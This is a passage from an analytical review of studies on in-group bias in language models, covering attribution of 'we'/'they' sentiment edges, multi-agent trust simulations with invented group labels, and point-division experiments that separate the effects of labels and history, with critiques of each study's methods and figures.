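score(edge) = | gradient of L at the receiving component · (sender's original output − sender's altered output) |

The bracket is how much the sender's output differs between the two prompts. The gradient is how fast L would change with a small change in the receiver's activity, and a single backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all components. An edge therefore gets a high score when the sender's output differs between the prompts and L is sensitive to the receiver's activity. For example, suppose the sender's output shifts by 0.2 in a direction where L rises by 0.5 per unit. The edge then scores 0.1. The estimate assumes that effects are proportional to the change in activity, and Prama and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss interactions when the two prompts produce very different activity.

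Replacing the identity with "abc" usually gave cleaner results than swapping the pronoun, so the researchers made it their standard contrast. But comparing "liberals" with "abc" finds the edges that carry the identity, whichever pronoun follows. Only the pronoun swap isolates the difference between "we" and "they", which is the bias in the paper's title.

### How much of the score the edges carry

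To check the ranking, the researchers kept the 30 highest-scoring edges, disabled the rest and computed L again. The shortfall in the table is the difference between this L and the full model's, under the "abc" contrast.

| Model | L after "we" | Shortfall | L after "they" | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.277 | 0.168 | 0.293 | 0.203 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.250 | 0.214 | 0.289 | 0.220 |
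| Llama-2 7B | 0.175 | 0.142 | 0.246 | 0.209 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.233 | 0.150 | 0.267 | 0.190 |

Prama and colleagues conclude that the 30 edges recover a substantial portion of the signal, which seems generous. The difference is 61% to 86% of the full score, so the edges reproduce at most 39% of it, assuming they undershoot. This is a lot for 30 edges out of tens or hundreds of thousands, but most of the score comes from elsewhere. The differences were the same or slightly larger with the pronoun swap.

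In the table, L is higher after "they" than after "we" in all four models, and a higher L means happier next words. So by the paper's definition of L, the next-word test doesn't show the bias that the edges are supposed to explain. The expected gap did appear when the researchers let the models write 30 tokens instead of one, on 75 matched pairs of prompts. The "we" texts were happier in every model, by roughly 0.4 to 0.8 of a standard deviation. But the researchers ranked the edges by the next word, not by the longer texts.

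They also patched the top 1% of edges, replacing the signals on those edges with signals from the altered prompt, and compared the effect with that of patching the same number of random edges. To see what else the patching changed, they tested the models on HellaSwag, a benchmark for choosing sensible continuations of a text.

| Model | Fall in bias score, top edges | Random edges | Fall on HellaSwag, top edges | Random edges |
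|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3% | 2% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 15% | 6% | 24% | 29% |
| Llama-2 7B | 26% | 6% | 64% | 66% |
| Llama-3 8B | 36% | 10% | 54% | 50% |

The top edges affect the bias score more than random ones do. But patching ten times as many barely helped in the Llama models, which again suggests that much of the score does not depend on these edges.

Patching also badly damaged the models' ability to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (a word or piece of a word). For Llama-3 it rose by more than 101,000. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so its predictions were little better than if it had given every token the same probability. A lower bias score means little in a model that can hardly predict English, and Prama and colleagues say that the reductions may partly reflect this general disruption.

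They interpret the damage as a sign that the pathways behind the bias are entangled with general language ability. But patching random edges did about as much harm on HellaSwag and raised perplexity even more, by about 303,000 for Llama-3, so it is hard to claim this about these pathways in particular. The experiment does show that cutting edges this crudely is not a usable way to remove the bias.

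### Shared and shifting pathways

If a model favours "us" over "them" by a single rule, that rule might use the same edges for both pronouns. The top 300 edges for "we" and the top 300 for "they" overlapped by 76% in GPT-2 Small, 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama-2 and 33% in Llama-3. The overlap expected by chance is less than 1%. But two unrelated tasks would probably also overlap more than chance, because some late connections affect almost everything a model writes. The overlap with the edges for a neutral task would have been a better comparison. Prama and colleagues also warn against treating the decline from 76% to 33% as a law of scale, since the four models differ in much besides size.

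Further training also changed which edges ranked highest. The researchers trained each model on the works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the prompts, and ranked the edges again. GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its top edges for "we", but Llama-2 kept only 2%. The researchers also applied a debiasing procedure from their 2025 paper, which trains a model to prefer neutral moral judgements about "we" and "they" sentences over biased ones. After debiasing, GPT-2 Small kept 98% of its top edges for "we" and Llama-3 kept none.

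The GPT-2 Small result is more surprising, because the debiasing procedure sharply reduced GPT-2's bias ratings in the earlier paper but left nearly all the top edges in place here. A list of edges is evidently a poor guide to how biased the model's output will be. The Llama-2 result is harder to interpret. The model's handling of identities may really have changed, or many edges may have had such similar scores that a little retraining reshuffled the top 300.

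### A rule about people or a habit of words

Even if the gap between "we" and "they" were traced perfectly, it might have little to do with how a model treats people. "They" often refers to things, such as shoes or bacteria. Sentences about things are usually neutral, and every neutral "They are" sentence raises the solidarity ratio. Companies and clubs introduce themselves with "We are", and these introductions tend to be complimentary. A base model learns to predict such sentences, so it should reproduce the difference whether or not it has any rule about groups. The similarity between models and human text is therefore equally consistent with a group schema and with learned patterns of word use.

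Differences in topic do not explain the whole gap. For the preprint, the researchers sorted sentences from 51 models into 60 topics and found that "we" and "they" sentences differed in topic. After they controlled for this, 44 of the models still showed solidarity and 37 still showed hostility. Topics are a rough control, though, because a company and its critics can write about the same topic in very different tones.

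A small test in the same supplement suggests that the gap comes from the words "we" and "they" themselves. The researchers gave GPT-2 the openings "As women, we are" and "As women, they are", and did the same for men, Republicans, Democrats and Cambridge students. The ratios were similar to those with no group named. In "As women, they are", "they" most naturally means the women, so both openings describe the same group and only the speaker's membership changes. A gap here looks more like the difference between describing oneself and describing someone else than like hostility to an out-group. "Consider yourself liberals. They are so" is similarly ambiguous, since "they" could be the liberals or their opponents.

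Written Chinese also allows a comparison between two forms of "they", a default form and a feminine one. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* found that the feminine form drew more toxic completions in several models. Both forms refer to people outside the speaker's group, so the extra toxicity must come from something the models learned about the feminine word or about women, rather than from a general rule about out-groups.

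The gap also depends on the text before the pronoun. The preprint also tested base models by placing part of a conversation with a chatbot before the sentence they had to complete. In the printed example, the user tells the chatbot that it can't read. After these conversations, hostility clearly exceeded solidarity, and solidarity fell in some models. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models picked up negative attitudes from the dialogues, but they also think the bias is too deep-rooted to come from context alone, since some models still showed a good deal of solidarity.

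The crossed design cannot separate a general tendency to write pleasant things after "we" from favouritism towards the model's own group, because the group the researcher assigns to the model is always "we". One way around this would be to have the same models divide points between labelled recipients. If the models with the widest pronoun gap also favoured recipients who shared their label, that would suggest the gap reflects more than vocabulary.

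## Invented labels in a society of agents

In a sentence completion, "they" can mean rivals, shoes or the speaker's own group. A researcher can avoid this ambiguity by telling the model which groups it and the recipient belong to. Lee did this with the invented names Kappa and Tilon, in a simulation where 20 agents interacted over hundreds of turns. An earlier study had used the same approach with single decisions.

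### An early test with a dictator game

In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) had language models play a dictator game with a simulated partner. A system prompt first assigned groups in one of four ways. Two came from the minimal group paradigm: drawing a colour from an envelope, or stating a preference between two painters. The other two were more realistic and grouped players by hometown or school.

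The model then chose between two pairs of payments. For example, it could take 400 points and leave its partner 200, or take 200 and leave its partner 600. The first option is better for the model, keeps it ahead and makes the payments more equal, while the second gives the larger total. Leng and Yuan estimated how much each of these four motives influenced a model's choices, and whether its influence changed when the partner shared the model's group. Their regression can be written as:

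choice = β₀ + Σₖ (βₖ + γₖ · same) · xₖ + error

The choice is +1 for the first option and −1 for the second. For each motive k, xₖ is +1 if the motive favours the first option, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it favours neither. The variable "same" is 1 when the players share a group and 0 otherwise. βₖ is the weight of a motive with an out-group partner, and γₖ is the change in that weight with an in-group partner. A positive γ for the total payment would mean the model gives the total more weight when its partner shares its group.

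In the 2024 revision, which covers eight GPT, Llama and Mistral models, higher-capacity models showed group identity effects more often. One would expect the opposite if larger models had mostly learned to suppress such effects, though all eight models are now old.

Chen writes that in every published minimal group study of language models found in a search, the model gave up nothing by its decision. Leng and Yuan's game is an exception, because the model often earned fewer points when it was generous to a partner. This matters because Chen later found much smaller label effects when the model had to give something up to be generous.

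### Twenty agents and two invented groups

Each of Lee's simulations used 20 copies of one model, ten labelled Kappa and ten Tilon. Each agent had a short personality description (such as "diplomatic and fair"), a summary of its past interactions, and a trust score for each of the other 19 agents. The scores ran from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5.

On each of 500 turns, the simulation paired an agent with a random partner. The agent could compliment its partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, respond neutrally, gossip about a third agent or criticise its partner. Because the pairing was random, an agent could favour its group only in how it treated its partner.

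Fixed rules then updated the trust scores. Each agent's trust in the other rose by 0.15 after a compliment, 0.20 after cooperation, and 0.10 after an alliance offer. It fell by 0.15 after criticism and did not change after a neutral response. Gossip lowered the speaker's trust in the listener, and the listener's trust in the third agent, by 0.05 each.

Lee tested six post-trained open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters under four conditions, with 20 runs of each:

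- In condition A, the agent saw its own label as an "internal group tag" but never saw its partner's label.
- In condition B, the agent saw both labels, and the label of every other agent in its list of trust scores.
- Condition C was the same as B, but agents could cooperate or offer alliances only twice in every ten of their own turns.
- Condition D was also the same as B, but without the labels in the trust list. The agent saw only two labels per turn, its own and its partner's, where condition B showed up to 21.

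The table gives the trust gap at the end of the runs, which is the average trust in members of an agent's own group minus the average trust in members of the other group. The last column gives the difference between the trust a single turn added when the partner shared the agent's label and when the partner did not.

| Model | A: hidden | B: visible | C: scarcity | D: two labels | Per-turn difference in B |
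|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −0.003 | +0.100 | +0.062 | +0.070 | 0.054 |
| Falcon-3 10B | −0.002 | +0.046 | +0.043 | +0.022 | 0.021 |
| Mistral-NeMo 12B | −0.003 | +0.038 | +0.013 | +0.029 | 0.022 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −0.002 | +0.033 | +0.009 | +0.010 | 0.019 |
| Gemma-2 9B | −0.006 | +0.033 | +0.031 | +0.025 | 0.018 |
| OLMo-2 7B | −0.005 | +0.014 | 0.000 | +0.004 | 0.011 |

All six models favoured their own group when the labels were visible. Lee averages over Kappas and Tilons, so a general preference for one name would cancel out. The gap therefore depends on whether the two agents share a label, as the group schema predicts. It could still come from the repeated word, because "Kappa" appears on two consecutive lines of the prompt when both agents are Kappas.

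Lee also reports standardised effects of 0.84 to 4.52. These are larger than the human figure of 0.32 for cooperation, but they measure the gap relative to the variation between runs of the same model. Lee warns against judging them by the usual standards for effect sizes.

### What the hidden labels control for

In condition A, the model could not tell which group its partner was in, so it could not have favoured its own group even if it was strongly inclined to. Lee nevertheless interprets the lack of bias in this condition as support for self-categorisation theory, the social psychology theory that a group influences people's behaviour only when the situation makes them conscious of it. The result does show that nothing else in the simulation, such as the trust rules, produces a gap by itself.

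Condition D is a better test of how prominent the labels need to be, because the model knew its partner's group in both B and D. With the small gaps in condition A subtracted, the two labels in D produced from 34% (Llama) to 80% (Mistral) of the effect in B. Lee concludes that repeating the labels strengthens the bias but does not cause it.

Condition A also provides the neutral baseline that many studies lack, because the same agents interact without knowing their partners' groups. Average trust among the Falcon agents was about 0.671 in this condition. When labels were visible, trust within groups was almost the same at 0.670, but trust between groups fell to 0.624. Falcon's gap is therefore a mild form of out-group derogation, in which agents mostly responded neutrally to the other group instead of acting friendly.

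Llama seems to have complimented its own group more than in the baseline (condition A) and the other group less. It complimented its own group 11.9 percentage points more often than the other, yet its overall use of each action changed by no more than 0.6 points from the baseline. That implies a rise of about 6 points for its own group and a fall of about 6 for the other.

No model criticised or gossiped more when it could see the labels. Lee emphasises that an auditor who counted only how often agents chose each action could therefore miss the bias. Counting actions separately for in-group and out-group recipients would reveal it.

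### From one choice to a trust gap

The trust gap depends on the simulation's rules as well as on the model. Each compliment adds 0.15 to trust, so Llama's 11.9-point difference in compliments should produce a trust difference of about 0.018 per turn, close to the measured 0.019. The 500 turns are divided among 190 possible pairs of agents, so each pair met about 2.6 times on average, which gives an expected gap of 0.05. The actual gap was 0.033, probably because trust is capped at 1 and Llama gave compliments on about 85% of turns, so some pairs would have reached the maximum.

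Lee gives a conversion rate of about 0.012 of trust for each percentage point of difference in treatment, based on a separate simulation without language models. For Llama's 11.9 points, this predicts a trust gap of 0.143, more than four times the actual gap. Lee's own check uses Llama's 5.3 points from the scarcity condition and still predicts almost twice the actual gap. The conversion rate is unreliable even within this simulation.

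Lee also expects longer runs to produce wider gaps, because the gaps were still growing at turn 500. They may keep growing for a while, but under the simulation's rules they can't do so indefinitely. The agents almost never criticised or gossiped, so trust almost never fell. As long as they sometimes complimented the other group, every score would eventually reach 1 and the gap would close. In a real network, the outcome would depend on how trust is lost as well as gained.

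The per-turn choices are better evidence about the models, but the first version of the paper, from May 2026, gives two ranges for the effect: 5 to 16 percentage points in the abstract and 6 to 30 in the main text. The main text's range matches condition B, where OLMo cooperated with its own group 6.3 points more often and Qwen3 responded neutrally to the other group 30.1 points more often. The abstract's range appears to come from the scarcity condition, where the largest differences ran from 5.3 points for Llama to 16.3 for Qwen3. That range leaves out OLMo, whose largest difference there was 0.5 points, although the abstract calls the range significant for all six models. Lee later retitled the paper *Language model agents show in-group trust bias invisible to standard behavioural audits*.

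### Label effect and history effect

Even the per-turn choices don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the model saw its trust scores on every turn, and those scores soon began to differ by group when labels were visible. Late in the run, a Kappa agent could see that it had mostly been friendlier to Kappas and continue the pattern. Chen's experiments with scripted histories show that such history effects can be strong.

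The history also complicates the comparison between conditions B and D. Removing the labels from the trust list meant they appeared less often in the model's input, but it also made it harder for the model to detect that it trusted one group more. Either change could explain some of the drop in bias.

Lee prints a pair of consecutive turns that seems to separate the effect of the label from that of past interactions. A Qwen3 agent in the Kappa group trusted two partners equally, at 0.50, but gave the Tilon partner a neutral greeting and the Kappa partner a compliment. Lee chose this example to illustrate the pattern, however, and the models' answers vary randomly, so one pair isn't enough to estimate the size of the label's effect. Comparing the first few turns of every run would be more informative, because all trust scores were still at or near 0.5 then.

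A single allocation avoids the problem because the model has no history to follow. Lee's later study, *Toward a social psychology of AI* (2026), uses single allocations and reports a human-like minimal group bias. Chen also describes the general finding from single allocations as agents favouring their own group when they divide points between others. Together with Leng and Yuan's dictator games, these results suggest that at least some models show a label effect without past behaviour to copy.

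### Scarcity without competition

In Sherif's summer camp, rivalry over prizes made the boys more hostile. Lee's scarcity condition was meant to create similar pressure, but it did not significantly increase the trust gap in any model. All six gaps were smaller than in condition B. The statistical tests were only for increases, so they can't show whether the decreases were reliable.

The scarcity rule is a weak test of competition. Each agent had its own allowance, so a Tilon lost nothing when a Kappa cooperated, and the groups had no prize to compete for. Lee acknowledges this difference from Sherif's study. Compliments also remained unlimited and raised trust almost as much as cooperation did.

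When an agent had used up its allowance, the simulation changed any further attempt to cooperate into a neutral response. This would tend to reduce OLMo's gap even if its choices stayed the same, because OLMo had cooperated on 68% of turns in condition B. Llama almost never cooperated or offered alliances, so the limit hardly restricted it. But its gap fell from 0.033 to 0.009 as its compliments rose to about 93% of turns, so merely mentioning a limited budget seems to have changed how it behaved.

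### What the models gave as reasons

Lee repeated conditions A and B and recorded the one-sentence reason the model gave for each action. With labels hidden, no model mentioned Kappa or Tilon in more than 1.1% of its reasons. With labels visible, the rate ranged from 6.9% for Gemma to 30.5% for Llama. Mistral, Falcon and Gemma mentioned the groups more often when their partner was in their own group, while OLMo, Llama and Qwen3 did so more often when their partner was in the other group.

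Lee takes this as evidence of deliberate social categorisation in the models' decisions, but the order of the output is a serious problem for this claim. The prompt required the model to write its action first, then its message to the partner, and its reason last. A language model writes one token at a time, so a reason written after the action can't have influenced it. The model may have used the label when it chose the action, but the reason it gave is an after-the-fact explanation.

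Models that mentioned the groups more often in their reasons also weren't consistently more biased. OLMo mentioned them in 27.4% of its reasons and had the smallest trust gap, while Qwen3 mentioned them in 14.2% and had the largest. The visible condition also put many more labels in the prompt, so models would probably have mentioned them more often even if the labels had no effect on their actions.

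Leng and Yuan asked for reasons before the choice, so the reasons could have influenced it. They found that mentions of fairness, altruism and cooperation made generous choices more likely. But a stated reason can still be wrong. In the sample response they print, the model prefers 200 points for itself and 600 for its partner over 400 for itself and 200 for its partner, on the grounds that the first split is more equitable, even though its payments are further apart.

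Lee gives an example of a reason Qwen3 wrote for treating an out-group agent neutrally, which begins "Since we are from rival groups". The standard prompt did not describe the groups as rivals. The model had probably learned to associate separate groups with rivalry, as a group schema would lead us to expect, but it could also have been playing the part that the labels suggested.

### Would real labels produce larger effects?

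Lee suggests that Kappa and Tilon give a lower bound for real groups, but the simulations did not test this prediction because none of them used a real identity label.

Another of Lee's experiments gives some reason to doubt that adding meaning to the labels always increases favouritism. Lee ran 360 more simulations with the same labels, but gave them strategic importance by telling agents in the prompt that group cohesion could give them an advantage and that competition between the groups mattered.

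| Model | Trust gap, neutral prompt | Trust gap, competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | +0.100 | +0.049 |
| Falcon | +0.046 | +0.053 |
| Mistral | +0.038 | −0.001 |
| Llama | +0.033 | +0.004 |
| Gemma | +0.033 | +0.004 |
| OLMo | +0.014 | +0.017 |

Under the competitive prompt, the trust gap fell in four models and rose slightly in two. Mistral, Llama and Gemma gave compliments on 98% to 99% of turns, which left little room to treat the groups differently. Qwen3 directed gossip at the other group, which it had hardly ever done under the neutral prompt, but its trust gap still halved.

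Lee uses these results to argue that the original bias was not simply compliance with a hint in the prompt, because a stronger hint should have produced more bias. The near-universal compliments weaken that argument, since a model that compliments nearly everyone can't show much bias, whatever the cause. A real label might not produce a larger effect for the same reason. If a real group's name made a model friendlier to everyone, the measured gap could shrink even if the model had stronger associations with that group.

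The hometowns and schools in Leng and Yuan's study don't settle the question either. The players learned whether they shared a hometown, which means more than sharing a colour but doesn't identify a partner with a particular nationality or party about which the model has learned specific attitudes. A direct test would keep the task fixed and change only the labels, as Soffer and colleagues later did with colours and real identities.

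## Arbitrary labels when giving has a cost

The favouritism in Lee's simulations could have come from the labels, from the record of past turns, or from the fact that agents gave up nothing by being kind. Chen varied each of these separately, using arbitrary labels throughout, on fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. The experiments used about 4,400 simulated societies and 3.3 million model calls.

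Chen concludes that models favour their own group because they have watched its members favour each other, and that the label has little effect once giving has a cost. The evidence for the effect of observed behaviour is strong, but the size of the label's effect depends on how one measures favouritism.

### Ten rounds of sharing

The standard society has eight agents in two groups, which have names such as Blue and Gold or Circle and Square. Chen reshuffled the group names for every society, so a model's bias toward one name would cancel out. The agents are identified to each other only by handles, A1 to A8.

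In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between two others, one from its own group and one from the other group. The simulation adds each division to the logs of the agents involved. For example, an agent's log might show that A7 of the Blue team gave that agent 4 points and gave the other 6 to A2, also Blue. After ten rounds, each agent's log has about thirty entries.

The agent then answers a series of questions, dividing ten points between two candidates in each. Every question is a separate call, so the model does not see its other answers. The two questions in a matched pair differ in only one respect, such as whether the labels are visible.

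The task has two versions. In the costless task, the prompt includes the line "Points go to them; you receive nothing either way." In the stake task, the agent can also keep points, so giving them away has a cost, though only a nominal one.

Favouritism, F, is the number of points that go to the in-group candidate minus the number that go to the out-group candidate. It runs from −10 to +10. Three of the conditions are enough to define the two main effects:

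| Condition | Record of the ten rounds | Candidates' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Withheld | Hidden |
| Label only | Withheld | Shown |
| History and label | Shown | Shown |

Label effect = F(label only) − F(baseline)

History effect = F(history and label) − F(label only)

In the baseline, the agent can't tell which candidate belongs to its group, so F should be close to zero. On the costless task, GPT-4.1-mini had a label effect of 6.23. That corresponds to giving about 8.1 points to the in-group candidate and 1.9 to the other when the labels were the only information it had about them.

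### When the model can keep points

When GPT-4.1-mini could keep points, its label effect fell to 1.84, while its history effect rose from 0.42 to 3.77. The table shows the same comparison for ten of the eighteen models, ordered by their label effect in the costless task.

| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, stake | History effect, costless | History effect, stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
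| GPT-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
| GPT-4o | 3.80 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 2.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.55 | 0.31 | −1.26 | 0.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

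Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points in the costless task. Chen reports that their median effect was about 6 points in that task and about 2 in the stake task, and the effect shrank for all twelve. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a partial exception, since its label effect shrank by only a quarter.

For every OpenAI model that responded to groups, the history effect was larger when the model had a stake, and it reached roughly 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15. Chen attributes the small history effects without a stake to a ceiling. If a model already gives the in-group nearly all the points based on the label alone, a history of favouritism can add little. This fits GPT-5.6-terra, which gave the in-group 9.57 points out of 10 before it saw any history. It fits GPT-4.1-mini less well, because that model could have given almost 4 more points but added less than half a point.

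### Changing one phrase at a time

Chen changed one phrase of the costless prompt at a time to find out what produced such lopsided choices, and repeated the no-history questions with 72 calls per version. Under the original wording, 54% to 58% of the answers gave all ten points to one candidate. When Chen deleted only the words "you receive nothing either way", this fell to 25%.

Deleting the phrase did not change the payoffs, since the agent still could not keep anything. So at least part of the extreme favouritism depended on telling the model that the choice was free. Chen interprets this as evidence that a free division between two groups encourages the model to act out its membership. But the phrase also closely matches the rules of Tajfel's experiment, so it could equally have made the prompt easier for the model to recognise.

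When the agent could keep points for itself, all-or-nothing answers fell to zero. This drop is less informative than it seems, because an agent that keeps even one point cannot give anybody all ten. The label effect in this version was about 2.6, and the agent kept about four points.

The agent divides the six remaining points so that the in-group candidate gets 2.6 more than the other. That works out to about 4.3 points against 1.7, or a 72% share for the in-group, although Chen describes the division as almost even.

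### Less favouritism, or fewer points to give

The 72% share suggests a problem with the main result, because favouritism measured in points can't exceed the number of points the agent gives away. An agent that keeps four of its ten points can favour its group by at most six, and one that keeps eight can favour it by at most two, however biased it is.

When GPT-4.1-mini had no option to keep points, its label effect was 6.23, equivalent to an in-group share of 81%. If the phrase test used the same model, as the surrounding results suggest, the option to keep points lowered that share to 72% and cut the gap in points by more than half, mostly because the model gave away fewer points in total.

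The models with the largest drops may have divided the points they gave away in nearly the same proportion as when giving was costless. Without a history, agents in the stake task kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, depending on the model. GPT-5.6-terra split the costless points about 9.8 to 0.2. If it had kept 7.6 points in the stake task and divided the other 2.4 in the same proportion, its label effect would have been 2.3, close to the measured 2.25. Chen does not report how much each model kept, so there is no way to tell how closely this example matches what happened.

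The better measure depends on the purpose. Someone who runs a system of agents cares how many points an outsider loses, and by that measure the bare label does much less harm when the model has a stake. The share is more informative for finding out whether a model has learned a rule of favoring its own group, because it isn't affected by how much the model keeps for itself. By that measure, the label effect may well remain mostly intact when the model has a stake.

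The history effect has the same problem, because an agent that becomes more generous without becoming more partial will still show more favouritism in points. Chen found that most models kept far less after a history, between 0 and 2.8 points, and calls this a norm of generosity that the history carries. GPT-5.6-terra's label and history effects under a stake add up to 10, which means that it gave everything to the in-group candidate after ten rounds. If it had given away 2.4 points before those rounds, nearly all of them to its own side, then the history increased its generosity more than its partiality.

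Greater generosity cannot make a model favour the other group, though, and it can't choose between two strangers. Chen ran both kinds of test.

### Strangers and longer histories

In the stranger test, the agent divides points between two newcomers, introduced by a single line in the log with their groups and the fact that they have not interacted with anyone yet. On GPT-4.1-mini, the history raised favouritism between these strangers by 3.49 points under a stake, nearly as much as the 3.77 for familiar agents. Thirteen of the 15 OpenAI models showed some transfer of favouritism to strangers. Since the newcomers had done nothing to deserve better or worse treatment, the label must have connected them to the behaviour in the log.

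Chen varied the number of rounds of history from 0 to 20 and found that favouritism generally rose with more rounds, then levelled off. It peaked after two rounds in GPT-5.6-terra but was still rising after ten or more in GPT-4.1 and o3. The number of rounds made no difference in GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-6 Astra.

Further checks on the design used GPT-4.1-mini. After scaling to ten points, its effects stayed the same for sums from 4 to 100 coins, which suggests that the model was responding to having the option to keep something rather than to the amount at stake. Its history effect fell from 5.95 points in societies of four agents to 3.49 in societies of eighteen, where group membership is harder to work out from the log. In a society with three agents in one group and nine in the other, the history effect was stronger for the minority (5.8 points) than for the majority (4.3).

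The models wrote these histories during the experiment. If agents start by favouring their own group because of the labels, the logs record that favouritism and give the agents who read them more reason to continue it. The label effect would then produce the history effect, so the two should not be treated as rival causes. To measure the effect of history alone, the experimenter has to write the histories.

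### Scripted histories

Chen replaced the agents' live histories with scripted ones of ten rounds. In the partisan script, each group favours itself. In the even-handed script, everyone splits the points 5–5. In the reversed script, the agent's own group favours the other group. In the fourth, the personal exception, the groups behave as in the partisan script, but the in-group candidate has given the agent 0 to 2 points out of 10 every time, and the out-group candidate has given it 8 to 10.

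All of these tests used the stake task and hid the candidates' labels in the final question, although the log still showed who belonged to which group.

| Model | Partisan | Even-handed | Reversed | Personal exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.06 | 0.20 | −0.83 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o | 5.77 | 0.47 | −5.28 | −1.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.23 | 1.18 | −8.10 | −5.70 |
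| GPT-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| o3 | 7.05 | 0.04 | −7.17 | −7.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

After the reversed script, all eighteen models gave more to the out-group candidate. After the even-handed one, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points.

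A model with a fixed preference for its own group should not behave like this. Suppose the preference is worth 3 points and the script can push favouritism 6 points in either direction. The partisan script would then produce +9 and the reversed script −3, and their average would equal the preference, 3. In Chen's figures, this average is between −0.6 and +0.6 for every OpenAI model. GPT-5.6-terra moved 8.96 points one way and 9.01 the other, which suggests almost no fixed preference. The calculation assumes that the two scripts are equally strong, but they would have to be very unequal to hide a large preference.

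The reversal is also evidence against the models merely repeating the textbook result. Chen makes this argument in reply to critics who suspect that apparently social behaviour in models comes from published research in the training data. A model that recognised the experiment and gave the expected answer would favour its own group after any script, including the one in which its group did the opposite. This argument applies only to choices made after a history. The label effect that appears before any history could still be repeated from the training data.

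The results are also consistent with a weaker form of the group schema, in which a model favours its own label by default but drops that preference as soon as it sees how people around it behave. This would explain why Chen observed a label effect with no history and a complete reversal under the reversed script. Small traces of such a default remain even after the even-handed script, where five OpenAI models still favoured their own group by more than 1 point. The reversal does rule out a preference strong enough to persist despite contrary evidence.

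### Conformity to a group or repayment of individuals

Chen calls the mechanism conformity, meaning that agents do what they have seen their group do. But they may also be reciprocating individuals' generosity. In the partisan script, members of the agent's own group have been generous to it and outsiders have not, so an agent that simply rewards whoever was generous to it would look partisan.

The personal exception puts the two in conflict. The four smallest OpenAI models still gave more to the in-group candidate who had treated them badly. The other eleven preferred the generous out-group candidate, some by nearly as much as under the reversed script. When the question showed the candidates' labels again, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o shifted back to a slight preference for their own group.

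Two more versions of the partisan script split it by source. One contained only the agent's own past allocations, and the other only everyone else's. Every OpenAI model except GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-6 Astra still favoured its group by 4.5 points or more when it saw only its own allocations. The agent continues the favouritism it sees in its own record. Repayment can't explain this, since the record contained no gifts to repay, and it isn't conformity to a group in the ordinary sense.

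Chen used an alias control to test how much the models relied on knowing individuals. After agents had lived through ten rounds, Chen hid the labels and gave the two familiar candidates new handles, so the agent could no longer connect them with anyone in its log. Favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, and from 6.58 to 0.11 on Claude Haiku 4.5. When the labels were visible, the new handles made no difference on 11 of the 15 and shifted the others by at most 1.4 points. An agent can therefore favour its group either by recognising the person or by reading the label.

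Chen uses this finding to criticise earlier work, including Lee's, which Chen says treated favouritism without visible labels as a lasting group bias. But Lee found no bias when labels were hidden. The two sets of results are compatible because Lee's agents had never seen anyone else's label in that condition, whereas Chen's had read the labels for ten rounds and could remember them.

The control makes Chen's scripted results harder to interpret, because those tests hid the labels too. The models must have been identifying the candidates by their handles, so they may have been applying a group's norm or responding to what each candidate had done. The stranger test is better evidence for a group norm, but Chen reports it for live histories, in which groups favoured themselves. A reversed script followed by a choice between two labelled strangers would show whether models extend a norm of favouring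 outsiders to strangers.

### Sensitivity to wording

Chen ran all fifteen OpenAI models on the original prompt and three rewrites. In the costless task, the label effect varied by 3 to 5 points across wordings. Replacing "group" with "team" pushed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-terra to the 10-point maximum.

The history effect under a stake was also unstable on the smaller models. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10 for GPT-4.1-mini, the model that had illustrated it best. The effect stayed within a 2-point range across wordings for only seven of the fifteen models. Nine of the stronger models kept a history effect above 2 points under every wording, and Chen makes the strong claim only for those nine. The label effect under a stake, measured in points, stayed small throughout.

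Chen treats the society as the unit of analysis because agents in the same society share a history, so each comparison rests on a modest sample of 4 to 8 societies. This is enough to detect effects of several points, such as GPT-4.1-mini's label effect when giving had no cost (95% interval 5.27 to 7.19), but less useful for deciding whether a remainder of half a point is real. New random seeds and lower sampling temperatures did not change the direction of any effect on the models that Chen retested.

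Chen is the study's only author, and because the results change so much with phrasing, it would help if a second team repeated the study with its own prompts. The study also has no real identity labels. A Blue agent has no reason to distrust Gold apart from the log, so a few lines of scripted behaviour can easily determine how it treats Gold. If the groups were Democrats and Republicans, what the model had already learned about both would also affect its behaviour, and the reversal might be much weaker.

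### The newest models

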